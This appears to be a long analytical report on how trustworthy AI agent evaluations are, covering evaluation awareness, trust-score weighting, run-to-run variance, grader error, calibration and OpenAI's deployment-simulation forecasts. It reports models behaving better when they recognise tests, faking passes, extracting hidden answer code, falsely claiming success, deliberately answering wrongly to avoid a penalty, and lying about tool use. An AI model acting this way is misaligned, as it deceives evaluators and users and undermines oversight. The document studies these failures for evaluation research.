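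Researchers can tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values quietly bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. For almost all of the models, stated awareness of being tested rose and the bias fell sharply. The paper argues that unstated awareness probably wasn't driving the bias in the original runs, because the note would have told an already aware model nothing new. This seems mostly right, but the note also tells the model outright that its behaviour is being examined, which may affect it more than a few suspicious details in a test would.

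Editing the chain of thought is a subtler method, and the results conflict. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, made similar edits to open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Bharadwaj summarises research by AISI and the company Goodfire, which concluded that stated awareness of being tested inflates measured safety in newer open models.

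The content of the remark may explain some of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared runs that kept a sentence about being in a test with runs that cut it and let the model continue. Sentences about a safety test raised refusals by 3.94 percentage points, while those about a capability test raised them by 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant. These estimates should be treated with caution because they cover only runs with no later mention of a test, and the model wrote another such remark 69% of the time after a safety sentence was cut. The results also depend heavily on the choice of comparison, since the raw refusal rates in the same groups differ by 7.9 points for safety and 12.0 for capability.

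Researchers can also steer a model by strengthening or weakening a pattern of its internal activity while it works. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic weakened patterns in Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that when Anthropic did something similar with the later Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

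Steering experiments look like the most direct evidence that awareness of a test makes models behave better, but steering may weaken more than that awareness. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity was different in sentences that mentioned a test, and held them at the level usual in other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons this way almost stopped the model from mentioning tests, and holding more also made it refuse clearly fewer harmful requests.

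The model even refused less often on questions where it had never mentioned a test. When the researchers held 30,000 neurons, refusals on those questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. When they held the same number of randomly chosen neurons, refusals fell only to 54.5%. Something other than the missing remarks about a test must have caused most of the fall to 46.4%.

To find out what, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the output that pushes the model towards refusing. They could then divide the total fall in refusals:

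| Possible cause of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| The model no longer writes that it is in a test | 4–10% at most |
| The same neurons also push directly towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Silent awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is small and could be zero. About half of the fall came from the researchers partly switching off refusal itself, not from awareness. This would fit the results for Mythos Preview, where steering affected cooperation with misuse much more than deception, although nobody has done the same analysis on that model. Silent awareness could still account for up to 47%, so the experiment doesn't rule it out. The experiment also covered only one model.

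A model that changes its behaviour when it recognises a test might be trying to give researchers what they seem to expect, rather than scheming. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered an open model using patterns linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This raised the model's awareness of tests about as much as steering with patterns linked to scheming did. The motive matters to people who want to fix the model, but either way a buyer can't assume that it will behave in production as it did in the test.

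Many models may barely change their behaviour between settings. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different settings. Only five had a gap above 1%. This is good evidence against assuming that every model behaves better in tests. A gap of just under 1% could still affect almost 2,000 of the shop's requests a day.

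### The effect on a trust score

Suppose the tests are just like live requests except that the agent can sometimes recognise them. Let $r_{\text{test}}$ be the share of tests that it takes for tests, and $r_{\text{live}}$ the share of live requests that it mistakes for tests. Its failure rate is $f_{\text{aware}}$ when it thinks it is in a test and $f_{\text{real}}$ when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{live rate} - \text{measured rate} = (r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{live}})(f_{\text{real}} - f_{\text{aware}})$$

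Recognising a test does not bias the estimate if the agent behaves the same either way, because the second bracket is zero. A difference in behaviour does not bias it either if the agent suspects live requests as often as tests. Agents do sometimes suspect live requests. Donnelly and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Qwen3.5-27B reasoned about being evaluated in 9.5% of its answers to conversations collected from real users. If an agent gets careless when it thinks nothing is real, the second bracket is negative and the test makes the agent look worse than it is.

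The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula, so running more of them leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose the refund agent fails on 4% of requests it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. Suppose also that it recognises half of the tests and never mistakes a live request for one. On average, the testers will measure a failure rate of 2.5%, which would mean 5,000 failures a day in production. The actual rate is 4%, or 8,000 failures a day.

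| Tests | Typical 95% interval | Contains the live rate of 4%? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.7% to 4.3% | Yes |
| 3,000 | 1.9% to 3.1% | No |
| 300,000 | 2.4% to 2.6% | No |

Increasing the number of tests from 300 to 300,000 narrows the interval from one that includes the right answer to one that excludes it, so the testers become very confident of a wrong answer. Averaging several components into a trust score won't help if they all come from tests the model can recognise, since they will probably all err in the same direction.

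The same problem affects a clean record. If the agent never fails when it recognises a test, only the unrecognised tests count as evidence. If it recognises 90% of the 3,000 tests, the ceiling on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no ceiling. This is the worst case, and the causal experiments suggest that most models are far from it. But testers need the recognition rate to correct the ceiling, and they can't get it by asking the model or reading its reasoning.

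### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use, which doesn't necessarily require an elaborate setting. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios where an agent has a chance to misbehave, and found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A test of the refund agent could include a detailed order history and still be recognisable as a test because it asks the agent to do something no shop would ask.

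The paper also found that awareness disappeared when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) no longer told the model to reflect on its own thinking. Removing that instruction is an easy fix and worth trying. However, "disappeared" may only mean that the researchers could no longer detect the awareness, given how badly probes did against Donnelly's § model.

Tests that replay real conversations, as OpenAI's deployment simulations do, are closer to ordinary use. Serious failures are harder to test this way because the situations that provoke them are rare. To find out whether an agent will steal a password, testers usually have to leave one within reach, and the situation looks more like a test when the password is easier to take.

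Unlike a developer testing a general-purpose model, the shop could let the agent handle live requests while the payment software holds each refund until a member of staff approves it. If nothing the agent reads reveals the hold, the agent cannot tell the trial from production, so $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{live}}$ are equal. But staff would have to check many refunds, and they would see only the kinds of fraud attempted during the trial.

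## Studies of whether trust scores are repeatable and valid

Even if the refund agent never recognises a test, a buyer can rely on its score of 97 only if the score is repeatable and valid. A score is repeatable if running the same tests again gives about the same number, and valid if it measures what the buyer thinks it measures, usually how the agent will behave in production.

### What the weights decide

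AgentAudit, the ten-component score from Nag and colleagues, caps the total at 30 if any of three components scores 29.9 or below. The three are security, tool faithfulness (whether the agent's reply matches what its tools returned) and execution integrity (whether the agent kept to the expected steps).

Suppose, for simplicity, that all ten components have equal weight. An agent that scores 95 on nine of them and 30 on security gets (9 × 95 + 30)/10 = 88.5, which is generous given its poor security. If its security score were 29, the average would be 88.4, but the cap would cut the total to 30. A second run could easily change the security score by one point, which here would change the total by 58.5 points.

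By default, AgentAudit gives security 8% of the total weight and instruction integrity, which measures whether the user's original request survives attempts to tamper with it, 15%. Nag and colleagues give more weight to stages whose failure spoils every later stage. This is a reasonable way to find where an agent fails, but it doesn't measure how much damage the failure does.

The security score is a weighted average over six kinds of attack, and instructions hidden in documents or emails make up 15% of it. Security has a weight of 0.08 in the total, so an agent that fell for every hidden instruction would lose only 0.08 × 15 = 1.2 points if its other scores stayed the same. Other components would probably fall too, but a shop owner whose agent reads order notes might be surprised that the security component alone deducts so little.

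Red Hat's framework, AgentTrust, is much harsher about undeclared tool use. If an agent uses a tool it never declared, even once, its whole score becomes zero. If it uses a declared tool for a request outside its job, it loses half of its score for that test. So the refund agent would score zero if it once consulted a calendar that its developer had forgotten to list. An agent that used its declared refund tool to pay one claim it should have refused could still score as much as 99.5%, if the total is a simple average over 100 tests. Red Hat reasons that undeclared tool use makes every other result untrustworthy. That makes sense when other agents rely on the declaration, but a shop would probably care more about the wrong payment.

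The zero rule also makes the score depend on how many tests are run. An agent that makes an undeclared call in one test in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of scoring zero after 100 tests, and about a 95% chance after 3,000.

Severity scales involve similar judgements. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so one high-severity violation in 100 tasks gives the same score, 0.99, as four low-severity ones. Customers whose addresses the agent had leaked might not accept that weighting. The scale is at least explicit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between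 levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Qi and colleagues report five properties separately instead of combining them into a single all-purpose score. They rank one agent above another only if it is at least as good on all five and better on at least one. If neither agent meets this test, the buyer has to decide which properties matter most for the intended use. This is more work for the buyer, but she doesn't have to rely on default weights chosen by someone else.

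### Running the same tests again

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for agents to fix. They built six agents from three models and two sets of scaffolding, and ran each agent ten times at each of two settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts at individual problems. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run, and some of those improvements may be entirely due to chance.

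One of the settings, temperature zero, should in theory make a model produce the same output every time, but the scores varied about as much as before. Servers round and order their calculations slightly differently from run to run, which can change a word early in the agent's work and so change the steps it takes afterwards.

The overall score also doesn't show how dependable an agent is on each task. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every problem had been equally hard for it, it would have solved fewer than 1% five times in a row. So it could reliably solve some problems, but its success on many others was partly a matter of chance.

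An agent's total score can stay nearly the same from run to run while its results on individual scenarios change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one agent five times. Its score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its gains and losses on those 16 mostly cancelled out in the total, but a customer who makes one request gets a single result, with nothing to offset a failure.

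The instability persists in newer models. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks five times with each of five agents, using tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments that scores each run as a pass, a partial success or a fail. Between runs, 18% of the tasks changed category for GPT-5.6 Sol and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measure of stability also varied between rounds. In an earlier round with Sonnet, which used the same settings and 87 tasks that included these 50, only 25.3% of the tasks changed category.

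All five agents scored lower on average when they repeated tasks that they had originally passed and that had moved between bands. We would expect this if some of the original passes were lucky. A buyer who chooses the agent with the best single result is selecting partly for luck.

The AgentAudit scores that Nag and colleagues published come from one run per model on each of nine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and GPT-5 averaged 80.6, but nearly all of that gap comes from two tasks on which GPT-5's score was capped at 30. On the other seven, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.6 and GPT-5 averaged 95.0. GPT-5 may really be weaker on the two capped tasks, but repeated runs would be needed to find out, as Nag and colleagues acknowledge.

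Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer models are more reliable by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most of the models coped well with simulated tool failures. Many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", a weakness that a test suite with only one wording of each request would not reveal.

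An agent can be consistent but wrong. One that always pays twice after a timeout, for example, would get a perfect score for consistency. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra was completely consistent, getting each decision right either on all three attempts or on none. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents didn't get any task fully right on all three attempts, and their failures tended to recur.

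### Passes the agent did not earn

Sediqin and colleagues also checked whether the agents' passes were justified. They reran each task's grader on the saved output, traced the answers to a calculation or a source, compared the agent's closing message with what had happened, and repeated the task.

On the 97 tasks that Sediqin and colleagues could grade again, Claude Opus 5 gave answers without traceable work 10.3% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 50.5%. These answers included values that matched the answer key but appeared in nothing the agent had run or read. They label such runs "gamed", but say the label does not establish an intention to cheat. The agents also often claimed success falsely, on anywhere from 17 of the 97 tasks for Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's false claims were exaggerations, such as saying every check had passed when its own figures showed otherwise.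 The rest concealed a definite fault in the work. If the refund agent did this, it would tell customers their money was on its way when it had sent nothing.

Of 84 recorded passes on the repeated tasks, 19 (22.6%) met the requirements of all four checks. This standard is demanding, because an agent that passes a task 95% of the time will still fail at least one of five repeats about 23% of the time, and so lose its pass. The researchers also rejected a pass when they couldn't rerun the grader, and excluding those cases raises the share to 25.7%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) did, and most of the others were rejected because the result changed between runs. The exact percentages depend on the benchmark and the rules, but on both benchmarks more than half of the passes had a problem that the score didn't show.

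The treatment of unearned passes can change a score completely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

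| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three figures describe the same model on the same tasks. METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure is easy to justify, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement, and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. A reader who saw only one of the figures, even with its interval, would not have known that the others were possible.

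### Errors by the grader

A grader can miss a failure, and it can also flag a run in which nothing went wrong. When failures are rare, the false flags can swamp the real ones. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, and its grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The reported failure rate is then

$$0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 1.09\%$$

This is about eleven times the true rate, and it would barely change if the agent became twice as bad:

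| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Share of flagged runs that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.2% | 1.18% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |

Testers can correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) has people label a sample of runs, compares their labels with the grader's verdicts to estimate both kinds of error, and then works backwards from the reported rate. In this example,

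$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - 1\%}{90\% - 1\%}$$

When failures are rare, the correction needs a very accurate estimate of the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of good runs but the testers believed it was 0.9%, they would calculate a true failure rate of 0.21%, more than double the correct figure. If they believed it was 1.1%, they would calculate a negative rate. People would have to label about 38,000 good runs to estimate the false-flag rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

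For a suite of 3,000 tests, it is easier to have someone read every transcript the grader flags, about 33 in this example. This removes the false flags but doesn't find failures the grader missed, which would be among the other 2,967 transcripts.

The grader flagged none of the refund agent's 3,000 runs. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of good runs would almost certainly have flagged some of them, so this one's false-flag rate must be far lower. It may be very accurate, or it may be lenient, in which case it probably also misses real failures. The owner can check by giving the grader transcripts with known failures and counting how many it catches.

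Grader errors can also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose two agents both fail 0.1% of the time, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of the first agent's good runs and 1.5% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer replies. The reported failure rates will be about 1.1% and 1.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a grader makes the same errors on every model, and finds that even a modest bias can create a false winner when two models are close.

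AgentAudit is open to this objection because Claude Sonnet 5 graded all five models and came first. The design can't rule out that it favoured itself, though the result doesn't show that it did. In a test with instructions hidden in an email, AgentAudit recorded that Sonnet 5 understood the malicious instruction and obeyed it, yet gave the run 91 out of 100. GPT-5, which avoided the attack because it didn't understand it, got 30. The record may be wrong, since AgentAudit also reported that both models obeyed a malicious instruction in a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Either way, a buyer who saw only the 91 would not know there was a problem to investigate.

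Answer keys contain mistakes too. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When they used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly. The agents' confidence also looked much better justified, because they no longer lost marks for correct answers they were sure of.

### Calibration

Many people will read a trust score of 97 as a 97% chance that things will go well. A probability is calibrated if events given a 97% chance happen about 97% of the time. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. If the refund agent fails on 3% of requests, software that gave every request a 97% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help staff decide which requests to check.

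A score can also distinguish successes from failures well without being calibrated. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a small model to predict whether a coding agent's run will fail. Given one successful run and one failed run from SWE-bench Verified, the model ranks them correctly about 77% of the time. The paper describes the model's output as a failure-likelihood score rather than a calibrated probability. Developers can often calibrate such scores by adjusting the numbers without changing their order, but they need to know how the runs turned out.

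The equivalent check for a trust score would be to follow many agents that scored about 97 before release and count how many failed seriously in production. No published study appears to have done this for any agent trust score. OpenAI has compared forecasts of particular kinds of misbehaviour with live traffic, but those forecasts were predicted rates for single models, not composite scores. Until someone does this check, the relationship between a score of 97 and the chance of a failure in production is unknown.

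Test designers often blur this distinction. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. They warn that benchmarks may mislead readers by presenting these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They recommend calling the result an "observed frequency" and combining it with an estimate of how often the relevant situation arises in real use. The new name would make the 97 harder to misread, though it wouldn't fix a bad test.

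The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that high-scoring models can still make harmful mistakes, but not how often they make them compared with low-scoring models, which a calibration study would need to measure.

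Such a study would need many agents. Suppose a score of 97 meant a 3% chance of a serious failure in the first year. Among 100 agents with that score, we would expect three failures, but anything from zero to seven would be unsurprising. If the true chance were 6%, the count would still fall in that range about three times in four. Developers also update their agents often, so many of the agents would no longer be the versions that were scored.

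Nobody can calculate a failure rate from public incident records, because they don't count the agents that ran without trouble. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events involving AI agents. Of the 336 in which a generative AI agent took action, 24% led to actual harm. They caution that this percentage reflects which events people reported and doesn't measure risk in production.

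The registry is more useful for finding gaps in test suites. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt-injection tests. The tests covered only three of the registry's twelve incident categories. Every test involved an attacker, while the registry contains 92 safety failures that had none.

### What scores do well

Uncalibrated scores are still useful for comparing agents, particularly when the scores are far apart. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the problems across its ten runs, while another with the same scaffolding solved between 61.8% and 65.0%. A single run of each would have identified the better one. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that models with comparable benchmark scores can have very different failure rates when they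 answer the same prompts many times. It also found that the size of the difference depended on which answers counted as failures.

Scores are especially useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, because testers can run both on identical tasks. Suppose the old refund agent fails 42 of 3,000 tests and the new one fails 52. If each version had been tested on a different sample of tasks, chance could easily explain a difference of ten failures. But suppose they took the same tests, and both failed 40 of them, only the old version failed another two, and only the new version failed another twelve. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as twelve to two would happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. The developer can also read the transcripts of the twelve new failures. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends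 a similar paired comparison using repeated runs, which can also detect smaller changes, such as when an agent that used to pass a task once in three attempts now passes it twice.

This comparison doesn't require the tests to match the production mix exactly, because a weakness in the suite affects both versions. A worse result shows only that the new version is worse on these tests, but that is usually enough reason to hold it back while someone investigates. The results are less clear when the samples are small. On Terminal-Bench, the share of passes that survived all of Sediqin and colleagues' checks rose from 10.5% of 19 passes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 37.8% of 37 passes for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only the fall in false claims of success was large enough to distinguish from noise.

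Tests are also better at ruling out poor agents than at approving good ones. If the refund agent pays $900 because a customer insists a manager approved it, the owner knows the agent can make this mistake, and she doesn't need to know how often customers try it. She should still read the transcript before rejecting the agent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes cases where graders counted refusals as failures, or a time limit cut off an agent that was merely slow. It also describes a model that reasoned it should answer questions wrongly on purpose to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

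Scores become less useful for these purposes once developers treat them as targets. Rabanser and colleagues warn that improving a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. A buyer can make it harder to fit an agent to the tests by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly.

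## Pre-release forecasts compared with behaviour in production

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened. They worked for OpenAI and used its conversations and graders, so the company was checking its own product. Their study is still some of the most direct evidence on whether a number calculated before release can predict live behaviour. It covers single models, however, and nobody has followed a large group of scored agents to see how many failed.

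### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and deletes everything after each message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to production as the developer can make it.
3. Software audits the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
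4. The developer adds any new types to the list, fixes the grading instructions and counts how often each type occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders count the same misbehaviours in live conversations.

If the shop already had a refund agent and wanted to replace its model, it could replay last month's requests through the new model with payments switched off. If the agent would have paid the wrong person in 6 of 100,000 replayed requests, the shop would forecast 12 such payments a day.

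Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with personal identifiers removed. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, eleven of which covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 graded all the replies.

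### Simpler forecasts to beat

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor had in production. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Because these prompts are much harder than normal traffic, the researchers fitted curves relating earlier models' results on them to the same models' rates in production, then used the curves to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Each curve was fitted to only three earlier models, and OpenAI had suitable prompts for only nine of the 20 categories.

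Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses before looking at the results. They expected the simulation to predict behaviour in production more accurately than the old model's rates, and more accurately than the Challenging Prompts. They also expected that no new type of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies.

To compare forecasts, they used a score based on how surprising each forecast made the actual count. If the forecast rate is $p$, and $K$ of $N$ live replies show the behaviour, the score is

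$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. An error of the same proportion counts about 100 times as much for a behaviour that is 100 times as common.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. After looking, they found two mistakes in the numbers for the simpler methods, and correcting both made the simulation look worse. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no better than the simpler method.

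| Forecasts | p-value against the old model's rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, results not yet seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not convincingly beat either method. The final comparison with the Challenging Prompts favours the simulation, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

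### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 of the comparable live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%). For changes of that size across all 20 categories, including those with no Challenging Prompts, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

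Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. All four models had passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. In production, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold, fell by more than half, and then rose more than fivefold, though it stayed below 5 in 100,000. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead would be much smaller, with nine of ten predictions correct against seven of ten for the Challenging Prompts.

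The 92% also applies only to behaviours that turned out to change a lot, and a developer can't know in advance which those will be. A more useful measure is how often the simulation was right when it forecast a large change. Going by the published rates for harmful content, it forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten. That is still good enough that a developer could reasonably delay a release to investigate such a forecast.

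### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. For 60 forecasts covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for copying GPT-5.2's live rates.

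The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the research, gives a median error of 1.5 times in either direction. If the shop's forecasts were equally good, a forecast of 20 wrong payments a day would typically mean a true figure somewhere between 13 and 30. The owner could plan around that, but some of the errors were much larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

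| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

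The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools to within 5%. This is impressive because the rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2, so assuming that the two models would behave alike would have led to a large underestimate.

Overall, though, the simulation did not perform better than that assumption. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less, because errors in the simulation sometimes exceeded the real change.

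The average also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been more accurate than the old model's rates, and without lying about tools, it would have been even less accurate by comparison. The p-value therefore shows only that, for one release and 20 behaviours, copying the old model's failure rates would have predicted the new model's about as well as simulation did, not that simulation is useless.

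### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.1 introduced this behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have detected it before release, although nobody had listed it beforehand. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period, so the evidence for the audit rests on a single case, which was relatively common and therefore easier to find.

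The simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. At the shop's volume, the owner would have expected three or four cases a day but seen 70. GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself. If $F$ is the forecast, $R$ is the rate in this extra replay and $L$ is the live rate, then

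$$\frac{F}{L} = \frac{F}{R} \times \frac{R}{L}$$

The ratio $F/R$ measures traffic error, which arises because people ask the new model different things than they asked the old one. The ratio $R/L$ measures environment error, which arises because the replay doesn't reproduce production exactly. The two errors can cancel out, so the forecast looks perfect if one ratio is 2 and the other is ½.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the production system, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging for chatbots, because developers can repair their own software more easily than they can predict what users will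 ask, but less so for the refund agent, which works almost entirely through tools that a replay has to imitate.

The traffic error may not stay small for every release. These were successive versions of a chatbot that people used in similar ways, and the researchers warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. Forecasts may also become inaccurate while the same model is in use. The typical category's rate varied more during a single model's time in production than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during this time. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, instead of the longer period they sampled.

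### Whether the model can tell it is a simulation

Replaying conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from production. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

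The traditional tests were often easy to spot, with exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A better measure of a model's awareness of being tested is what it reasons about unprompted while it works. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the samples in traditional alignment tests. In simulated conversations, every measure of awareness was within 2.6 times its rate in production. Because these rates are so close, awareness of being tested should barely bias the forecast.

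However, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the newer model might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on what its tools return. An unreleased agent with access to the real tools could do damage during the test, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools.

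The researchers started with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent, Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5, which had not yet been released, redid the last part. The model that simulated the tools had the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands on the copied code and return the real result instead of inventing one.

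To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

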